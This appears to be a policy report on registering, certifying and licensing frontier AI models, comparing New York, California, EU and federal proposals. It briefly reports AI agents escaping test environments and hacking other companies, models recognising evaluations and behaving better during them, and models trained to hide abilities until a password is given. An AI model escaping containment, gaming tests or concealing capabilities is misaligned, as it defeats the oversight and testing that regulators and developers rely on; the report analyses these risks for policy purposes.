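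New York is still building its registration system. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DIGIT, the state office that runs the register (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes. The act requires DIGIT to publish a list of the companies that register, but neither the law nor the state's announcement named any, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

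The act's incident reports may leave out important warnings. Spangler describes several cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Under the act, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if someone is killed or injured. Developers must also report some cases where a model deceives its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. They might not have to report an escape that costs a few companies some money.

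Every frontier developer must report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, which leaves another gap for smaller companies.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act that March, after changes that brought it closer to SB 53 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and model reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

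The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when one of its general-purpose models meets the test for "systemic risk". The Commission keeps a public list of these models.

| | New York, RAISE Act | California, SB 53 | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what triggers the main duties | A developer with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | The same | A model above 10^25 operations, or one the Commission designates |
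| Filing | Statement of identity, owners and contacts | No registration, but a published safety framework and model reports | A notice for each model |
| Deadline | January 1, 2027, then every two years | Model report due by release | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the company learns that it will |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 a day for not filing; $1 million, then $3 million, for violations such as unreported incidents | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
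| Enforcement | Starts January 1, 2027 | Possible since January 2026 | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Tier | Registration | None of the three | Registration |

California's SB 53 is a disclosure law. The state keeps no register that developers must join, issues no certificates and does not require developers to ask permission. In New York, DIGIT can compare its list of companies with the quarterly summaries it receives and see which companies have sent nothing. California receives similar summaries but has no register to check them against.

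The European notice is registration because a company can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. Unusually, companies may want to stay off the list, because a listed model brings extra duties to test it and reduce its risks. A company can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can later require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, as in a product recall, but that doesn't make the notice a licence.

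China also has a filing system, for algorithms that could influence public opinion.

### The draft federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft has drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

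The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the draft as covering transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. On that description, the draft is closest to California's disclosure law and creates none of the three tiers. It would become a licensing law if developers had to pass the tests before releasing a model, and a registration law if they had to join an official list.

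The federal government may also try to stop states from regulating AI on their own. President Trump's December 2025 order on AI policy created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back innovation. A successful challenge could end New York's register before it produces much evidence.

Until Congress acts, the states could at least pool what they learn. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulation.

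### Unchecked and self-reported filings

Registers fail most obviously when nobody checks the filings. After midsize American investment advisers moved to state supervision, complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources, even though the firms remained registered.

New York could repeat this mistake. The act requires DIGIT to review the incident reports that developers send, but not their registration statements or safety frameworks. Developers don't have to send DIGIT their frameworks unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring it. Money is a problem at the federal level too. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, cannot reliably assess models on a budget of $15 million.

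New York's best answer is to make large developers pay to run the system, so that DIGIT relies less on the state's general budget. The state is also setting up a research centre that will test frontier systems independently (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The centre has $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch.

McKernon and colleagues want governments to run registers themselves so that officials build technical knowledge. They point to Boeing, which American aviation regulators allowed to certify parts of its own work, as a warning against delegating too much. Government staff can still miss things if there are too few of them.

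Even careful officials can struggle if all their information comes from the developer. McKernon and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion over software that cheated emissions tests. Even without cheating, the register they propose would ask only for the results of tests a developer had chosen to run, so a company that looked for fewer dangers would have fewer to report.

To keep filings accurate, supporters of registers mostly propose penalties for false statements. New York's act penalizes false statements but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Inspections would do more to ensure accuracy. Under the US system for dangerous pathogens and toxins, laboratories register who has access and how they secure the material, and inspectors then verify the filings. Illinois has taken a step in this direction by requiring outside audits of large frontier developers.

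Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch, because researchers and journalists can't check confidential filings. Incident reports in New York are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2028 DIGIT will give state leaders only anonymised totals. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed register would contain trade secrets and possibly instructions for misusing a model. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting such details in government systems could attract attackers. Publishing the dates and general causes of incidents would be a reasonable compromise.

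### Outdated thresholds and missing developers

McKernon and colleagues chose thresholds that no model released before 2024 had reached, and expected governments to keep revising them. New York's threshold is written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it, although from 2028 DIGIT can use its annual report to recommend changes. The European Commission can change its own threshold and designate a risky model that falls below it, so the EU is better prepared than New York for small but capable models.

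New York counts the computing a developer uses to improve a model after its original training run. This covers some models that would otherwise be missed, but not those that become more capable by using more computing for each answer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid part of the problem by regulating large developers instead of particular models. New York combines the two approaches by requiring companies to register only if they have a model above the threshold.

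A register of models also needs a rule for updates. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group related models into a family and file in full only when a new model exceeded the most capable earlier version by, for example, 20% in size, training compute or data. Read literally, this rule would let a developer release five versions in a row, each trained with 15% more compute than the last, and so double training compute without a full filing. The twice-yearly updates might reveal this, but measuring growth from the last full filing would prevent it.

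Registration will be hard to enforce against some developers, wherever the threshold is set. The RAISE Act applies to any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a large foreign company that sells a model there must register. But the state may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

Hadfield would reach foreign developers by requiring customers to check the register, since a foreign developer would then have to register to sell to law-abiding American businesses. New York's act does not include this duty. The duty would work better for paid services than for published weights, which anyone can download and run privately. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check the register before using published weights, and criminals would not check it anyway.

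Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2023 that a register would help even with developers who refuse to sign it, because refusing would mark them out for closer scrutiny. This is true only if the authorities can find those developers another way, for instance through the data centres that sell them computing power.

### When a listing looks like approval

A business that sees a model on an official register may assume that somebody has tested it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen with AI, but parts of the registry proposals would encourage this assumption. McKernon and colleagues want a public search tool that shows whether a model is registered, which is fairly harmless. They also suggest a logo for registered models and at one point call it a "stamp of approval", although their register would not require a model to pass any test.

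They would run a campaign alongside the logo to teach businesses what it means. It would be simpler to have no logo and to forbid developers to advertise a listing as an endorsement. American law already forbids registered investment advisers to suggest that the government has approved them. This is less of a problem in New York because its public list will name only companies, but the act does not stop a company from boasting about being on the list.

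### From register to permit

Friedman expected registration to lead to certification and licensing, and the registry proposals give his view some support. Hadfield and colleagues described registration as a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it. McKernon and colleagues say that their register is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also say it could support policies such as licensing, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and compulsory off-switches.

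New York's politicians are already considering stricter rules. When Hochul introduced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September, she said that the state could investigate an AI "kill switch". By late November she was promising to make AI regulation a main topic of her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). The proposed extension of the RAISE Act would add audits by state-licensed auditors. Much of the pressure for stricter rules in New York is coming from politicians worried about safety, whereas Friedman expected it to come from the trade itself.

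Supporters of registers answer that they would keep the filing duties small and add requirements only when evidence justified them. New York's law partly limits such additions. DIGIT can make a rule requiring more information from developers, but the act does not let it make them ask for permission, so the legislature would have to vote for a licence. That vote would be a failure of the register if legislators required a licence simply because they already had a list of companies to apply it to, but not if the filings had revealed a danger that only a licence could control.

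## Can certification make frontier models safer?

Certification can make frontier models somewhat safer if customers, insurers or courts treat certified developers better than uncertified ones. It does nothing about a developer that never applies. The main schemes so far also do not certify that any particular model is safe. The EU's Code of Practice records developers' promises, a new California law provides for approving auditors, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures.

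### What a certificate would consist of

A certifier that wants to attest that a model won't help a novice make a dangerous pathogen needs a written standard that defines "help" and tests that show whether the model gives any. If the model passes, the developer may display a certification mark for a fixed period, such as a year. The certificate also needs a rule for deciding whether the test results still count after a change, such as the developer connecting the model to new software.

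The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 covered most of these parts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), each private certifier would have had to say how long its certificates lasted and how large a technical change would require a new one. It would also have had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements. The committee couldn't tell from the text whether certifiers would approve developers, models or both, and the bill's author agreed to limit certificates to specific models and applications. Developers could still have released models without a certificate, whereas *Certified Safe*, despite its title, proposes requiring a licence.

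### Who would act on it

Business customers have a reason to care about faults that would hurt them. A bank buying an AI system also has lawyers and security staff to read a certificate, unlike homeowners, who ignored licence badges when hiring painters.

Public agencies can go further by refusing to buy uncertified models. The certificate would then work like the ones health workers need to receive Medicaid payments.

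Insurers and courts matter most for harm to third parties, which buyers have little reason to pay to prevent. An insurer could charge certified developers less, and a court could treat a certificate as evidence that the developer took care. Neither helps much with a disaster that costs more than the developer and its insurer can pay.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them a way to show that they are doing so. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which drew on more than 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the safety and security chapter. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

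Under the safety chapter, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a new model or significantly updates an old one, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. It must also report serious incidents and secure its models. Independent evaluators must assess each model too, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for models that have already proved comparably safe and for developers that can't secure qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

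To sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), a senior executive sends the European Commission a form, and nobody tests the company's models first. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere", and a company can withdraw it at any time. Signing is therefore weaker than certification, because the public list of signatories only shows which companies have promised to follow the Code.

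Signing the Code still has practical advantages, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code. Other developers must show that they comply with the act another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and access to their models. The law firm Bristows adds that the Commission may count a signature in a company's favour when it sets a fine.

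The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. The Commission says the Code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

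Nobody can yet say whether signing has made models safer. For the first year, the Commission treated signatories that fell short as acting in good faith, and it could not fine anyone until August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

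*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed the Code, so signing doesn't rule out incidents. They might have had more if they hadn't signed, but almost every leading Western developer did, which leaves researchers few non-signatories to compare them with.

### California's SB 813

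The March 2025 version of SB 813 was much stronger than the law that passed. Under it, the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a defence in court against any claim except intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

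The Senate Judiciary Committee called the legal protection for certified products "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't sue the company or the developer. The committee feared that companies would avoid looking for problems in certified products and that developers would do only what the certificate required. It also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win business.

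The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption". A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Later versions dropped the presumption as well. At one stage, the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission.

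The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 is far milder. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a voluntary framework. According to CIO Dive, Newsom also signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

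The amount of legal protection a certificate gives affects how much developers spend on safety beyond what the certificate requires. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on an extra safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The table uses an assumed 80% chance that victims would win full damages if there were no certificate, and rough guesses about how far each version of the bill would reduce that chance.

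| Effect of the certificate or audit in court | Victims' chance of winning | Average saving from the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $16 million | Yes |
| Complete defence | 0% | $0 | No |
| Presumption of due care | 40% | $8 million | No |
| Relevant evidence only | 70% | $14 million | Yes |

The final law therefore weakens developers' existing reasons to be careful the least, but it also gives them the least reason to pay for an audit. Any certificate that attracts developers with legal protection faces this trade-off. Lower insurance premiums and government contracts are better rewards because they don't reduce victims' rights.

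### ISO/IEC 42001 and other checks on management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. To earn the certificate, a company needs an AI policy and clear responsibilities for carrying it out. It has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body checks that the company does all this. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller checks each year.

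The certificate covers the company's procedures and doesn't guarantee that any of its models is safe. Suppose a developer requires committee approval for any model that can guide a novice through more than 20% of the steps in making a pathogen. An auditor can confirm that the committee met, saw the test results and recorded its decision. But the standard doesn't specify a safe limit, so a rival with a limit of 60% might earn the same certificate.

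Checks on management do have one advantage over tests of a model. Good procedures carry over to the next model, whereas test results don't.

Amendments moved SB 813 in the same direction. An earlier version defined an audit as a check on whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. In the final law, an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. These are easier to audit, but a buyer learns less about the model.

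### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious role for private certifiers. In their "regulatory markets", the government would decide what result it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. For example, it might require that a model not raise the risk of a terrorist building a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools. Each regulator would write its own tests and rules for meeting that goal, and AI companies would choose which regulator to sign up with.

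Companies that failed to sign up with a regulator, or to stay in good standing with it, would face penalties. The scheme is therefore licensing by private firms, though a voluntary version would be certification.

The closest existing example is FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers. It writes rules for its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, while the SEC approves the rules and supervises FINRA itself. But brokers can't choose a competing regulator. Hadfield wants private regulators to compete because nobody yet knows how to test AI well, and firms that could profit from better tests would invest in developing them.

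Hadfield responds to the fear of a race to the bottom by arguing that a private regulator would lose its whole business if the government found that it had missed its goals. This is convincing when the government can measure results. For example, officials will soon know if the self-driving cars approved by one regulator crash more often than human drivers do.

The case for certification is much less convincing for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator's customers together have a 2% chance of causing one each year, and a strict regulator's customers have a 0.5% chance. On average, the government would wait 50 years for the first catastrophe and 200 for the second. Until then, both regulators would have perfect records, and the lax one would probably be cheaper. Officials would therefore have to judge the regulators' tests directly, which takes expertise that governments lack.

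There may also be too few frontier developers for such a market. If three regulators split nine developers evenly, suspending one regulator would leave a third of the developers without one. Hadfield suggests rules that make it easy for companies to switch regulators, which would help, but a government might still hesitate to suspend a regulator during a major release.

### How certificates fail

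Voluntary certification misses the developers that cause the most concern if they don't apply. They may lose few customers by staying out when the harm falls on third parties. The EU reduces this problem by placing legal duties on every developer and watching non-signatories more closely. California's SB 813 includes neither measure, although the state's separate disclosure law still applies to large developers.

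Standards also tend to follow what certifiers can measure. Hadfield mentions a draft Chinese standard from 2024 under which a model must answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". Such a test is cheap and easy to repeat, but developers can train for it, and it covers only the dangers its questions address. Guha and colleagues point out that a goal such as fairness has several technical definitions that can conflict, so a model could earn a certificate under one and fail under another.

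Even an accurate mark can mislead if buyers think it covers more than it does. A hospital might take a certificate for good management as evidence that a model gives sound medical advice. SB 813 requires the state agency to post a prominent statement on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Few buyers will visit the website, so the mark itself would be a better place to describe what the certifier tested.

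A certificate can also remain valid after the developer changes the model that passed the tests. If a certificate lasts a year and the developer updates the model every two months, customers will end the year using a version five updates newer than the certified one. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a model over the internet struggle to tell whether the developer has since changed it, or even which model answered a particular question.

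Retesting after every update would be slow and expensive. As with a register, a sensible rule would measure change from the last version checked, and it should count changes to the model's tools and safeguards as well as to the model itself. The certifier could also keep a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, so that an inspector could check whether the developer was still using them.

### When models recognise tests

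By 2026, developers' own safety tests had found signs that some models could detect when they were being evaluated. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Volkswagen built its emissions software to cheat tests in a similar way, but an AI model can do this without anyone at the developer intending it.

Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones while passing all the safe ones. About 1.1% of the models that pass will be dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 4.5 of the 10 on average, and 5.8% of the models that pass will be dangerous. If all of them recognise it, the share is 10%, the same as before the test. The certificate is the same in all three cases, and the certifier may not know which one applies.

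Certification tests are least reliable when they measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. Tests of ability are more reliable when the model succeeds, because it can't demonstrate a skill it lacks. A result showing that a model can break into computer systems is therefore still informative. A low score is weaker evidence, because the model may have performed below its ability. Inspections of a developer's security don't depend on the model's behaviour.

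Certifiers can reduce the problem by looking at more than a model's answers. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU's Code entitles outside evaluators to see a model's internal activity and written reasoning. These may show whether the model treated an exercise as a test. Certifiers can also make tests more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. Even these measures would not justify a certificate that just calls a model safe. A more accurate certificate would state what the model did under named conditions and what evidence there was that it recognised them as a test.

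### Building standards for a later licence

Supporters of certification can accept most of these criticisms and still want to start now, because a licence needs standards and people who can apply them. A government that required a licence today would have to develop the test at the same time. According to the Assembly committee, business groups opposing California's auditor bill described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

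In 2024 Anthropic expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement, but thought the way to learn what worked was to build a prototype and gather evidence. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had concluded that the dangers had arrived and that the government should be able to block the release of models that fail tests. The draft Great American AI Act would take a step towards compulsory checks by making large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year.

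The EU's Code shows how a voluntary scheme can make vague duties more exact. It commits developers to assigning responsibility for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four roles, including overseeing risks and providing assurance that controls work, and turns the commitment into a detailed checklist. A future licensing authority could use such a list from the start.

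A detailed standard can still be a poor one. Certifiers will learn which tests predict harm only if they follow models after approval and report the failures as well as the successes. SB 813 requires approved auditors to send the state yearly summaries of their methods, but not to report how the models they assessed turned out. The first summary also isn't due until at least a year after the state approves an auditor, so if California only just meets its own deadline, legislators will have no summaries to learn from until 2029.

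## How would a licence for frontier models work, and what are the objections?

Licensing would cover developers who skip voluntary certification, because nobody could lawfully release a frontier model without permission. Stricter versions would also require permission to train one. But a slow or mistaken regulator could keep a good model from everyone who would have used it. Politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed several schemes since 2023, though some that sound like licensing would let a developer release a model first and answer to the regulator later.

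### The first proposals

When Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, he said OpenAI supported "pre-deployment risk assessments" as part of it. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before a model's release. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for a law. As *Certified Safe* describes it, to get the required licence, developers would have had to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report harmful incidents. Officials could have audited any company that applied.

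*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, explained why a licence to deploy might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally, try them on paid testers, and may never sell some of them. A licence to develop would cover these cases. There is a precedent in American aviation, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it, even for research.

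The paper reserved licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not control. It recommended that governments invest in standards and tests first, and it did not recommend licensing the models of 2023.

### One design, gate by gate

*Certified Safe* turned the idea into a full procedure, based mainly on how the FAA approves new aircraft. A hypothetical federal agency would follow a model through five phases.

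| Phase | What happens | What the developer needs in order to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans with the agency | A report of planned training compute; only projects above 10^26 operations need to continue |
| Before training | The developer describes the model, the training schedule, the abilities it expects at each stage, its safety measures and its security | Authorisation to train |
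| Training | The agency monitors the run and writes a list of safety requirements, while the developer plans a test for each one | An agreed list, an agreed test plan and a finished model |
| Showing compliance | The developer runs the tests, and the agency checks the results and repeats some of the tests itself | Permission to deploy, with conditions |
| After deployment | The developer keeps testing the model and reports incidents, and the agency inspects | Continued compliance, since the agency can suspend or revoke its permission |

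A hypothetical developer plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model called Heron. It wants to offer Heron on a chat website and let business customers train their own versions.

The developer predicts that Heron will solve 40–50% of a set of hard programming problems a third of the way through training, but it solves 62%. The developer has to revise its later predictions, and the agency may demand better security, because thieves have more reason to steal a more capable model. If Heron already matched the best models in the world and was still improving fast, the agency could pause the run. Developers would therefore try to predict accurately, to avoid paying for security they didn't need if they guessed too high or risking a pause if they guessed too low.

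Meanwhile the agency writes its requirements. One is that Heron must complete no more than 5% of a set of tasks in planning dangerous biological work, even when testers use every method that customers will have. On the chat website, Heron completes 2%. But after testers train it further, as business customers could, its safeguards wear off and it completes 30%, so it fails the requirement.

The agency could ask for more evidence if the results were unclear, but here they are clear, so the developer has two choices. It can change Heron, but must then repeat a large share of the tests. Or it can give up the service for business customers and ask to release Heron only on the website. The agency would then issue a document that states where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other release would be illegal.

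A product that fails a test can therefore still reach the market under a narrower licence. The agency has this option only because the developer can control how people use Heron. If the developer published Heron's weights, anyone could train away the safeguards, and no condition in the licence would help.

The procedure depends on requirements that a test can conclusively check. American aviation rules have many, such as the requirement that a two-engine airliner be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at every point of its take-off path from 400 feet up. Nobody can yet write an equally exact rule to ensure that a model won't deceive its developer. *Certified Safe* grades 12 difficulties with its own scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme needs much more research to succeed. These include writing a complete list of requirements and finding tests that prove a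 model meets them.

Another problem is secret deployment. A developer could get permission for one version and release another, or use an unapproved model inside the company. It could also hide a model's abilities from the agency by training it to imitate a weaker one until somebody enters a password. Inspections and protection for whistleblowers would make this riskier for the developer, but *Certified Safe* does not treat the problem as solved.

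### What drug approval can teach

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether the American system for approving drugs would suit frontier AI. Under that system, the regulator can order tests and veto the product. A drug company tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than the company does. It also tries to keep the regulator's trust, because most of its profits will come from drugs it has yet to submit. AI developers replace their models often, so they would have the same reason to keep the regulator's trust.

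Other parts of the drug approval system fit AI poorly. A drug stays chemically the same, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients. AI models keep changing, so evidence about one version may be of little use in judging the next. A drug that fails its trials is also harmless in storage, whereas someone can steal and use a model that failed its tests. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether an approval system for AI would have to cover training runs or data centres as well as releases.

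Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often and how badly. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms an advanced AI model might cause. Tests tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

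Regulators would also find it hard to monitor the tests. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and public funders, so they are hard to hide, but AI developers can test models on their own computers. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less scrutiny. Even drug companies don't always complete the studies they promise. They agreed to carry out 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later.

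The structure of the AI industry suits approval better. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and the companies that supply their computing power can see very large training runs.

Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for an effective approval system might not exist yet, but could develop. Drug regulation grew in steps. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but the government gained a general veto over new drugs only in 1938, as testing methods improved. On this view, registers and incident reports are useful partly because officials learn from them what a later licence should test.

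Regulators could also use a stand-in measure, as the FDA does when it approves many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to find out whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could likewise measure how many steps towards a biological weapon a model can explain. The weakness is that doctors can eventually check whether smaller tumours mean longer lives, whereas testing the regulator's measure in the same way would take the kind of disaster it is trying to prevent.

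The same problem limits any plan to learn gradually. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harms could be hard to recover from, so waiting for evidence may be a mistake.

Doubts about measurement now apply more to some dangers than to others. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A regulator can count successful break-ins, so it could write a fairly exact requirement about hacking, but it has no similar measure of the risk that developers will lose control of a model. A first licence would therefore be easiest to justify if it covered hacking, help with biological weapons and the security of model weights, and left the rest to continuing supervision.

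### What Anthropic would let the government block

The discovery of those vulnerabilities helped change Anthropic's position. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company had supported only transparency laws because rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers. He now compares frontier models to aircraft and would let the government block or reverse an unsafe release.

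Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes detailed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, and an outside evaluator would review their assessment of the risks.

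In one version of the framework, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

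The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict access to a model already in use.

This power lets the agency stop releases only after a violation, so it isn't a licence, despite Amodei's comparison with aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a new design until the FAA approves it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer may release a model unless the agency has found a violation, and it doesn't have to wait for the evaluator's review before each release. The ban on further models comes closest to licensing, because after a violation the developer can't release its next model until it has corrected the violation.

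Heron's developer could therefore have launched both of its services on the same day. If an evaluator later discovered that customers could easily remove the safeguards, the agency could try to have the business service shut down, but that would come too late for a model with published weights.

Anthropic also offers ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency might have to sue the developer and persuade a judge. In an emergency it could issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk. This last limit would protect developers from officials who favour a rival, but if the agency's scientists found a danger that a qualified evaluator had missed, the agency could not block the model because of it. Safety would then depend heavily on how good the evaluators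 were.

OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked for licensing in 2023, published a weaker proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a release.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, but he would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the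 next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

A power to block training is a licence if every large training run needs permission in advance, and a stop order if officials may only step in when a run looks dangerous. The waiting period is neither, because it ends automatically, without an official's approval.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | If officials do nothing | Type of rule |
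|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Work on advanced models by unlicensed developers | The developer must wait | Licence |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Training and release | The developer must wait | Licence, with approval of each model |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No releases, on the evaluator's findings | The release goes ahead | Testing without a veto |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Further releases and, in extreme cases, use of released models | The release goes ahead | Stop order after a violation |
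| Amodei, November 2026 | Risky training | It depends on whether training needs permission in advance | Licence or stop order |

### Would it protect the companies that ask for it?

The November plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Friedman predicted that established members of a trade would ask for licensing, and leading AI companies have been asking for some form of it since 2023.

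Anthropic's own thresholds are good evidence against the charge that it wants to keep out start-ups. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending would be exempt, however much compute it used. The burden would be heaviest for companies just above those thresholds. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would add 5% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion, but only 0.25% to those of one that spends $20 billion. That could slow a new competitor to the leading companies, though probably not by much.

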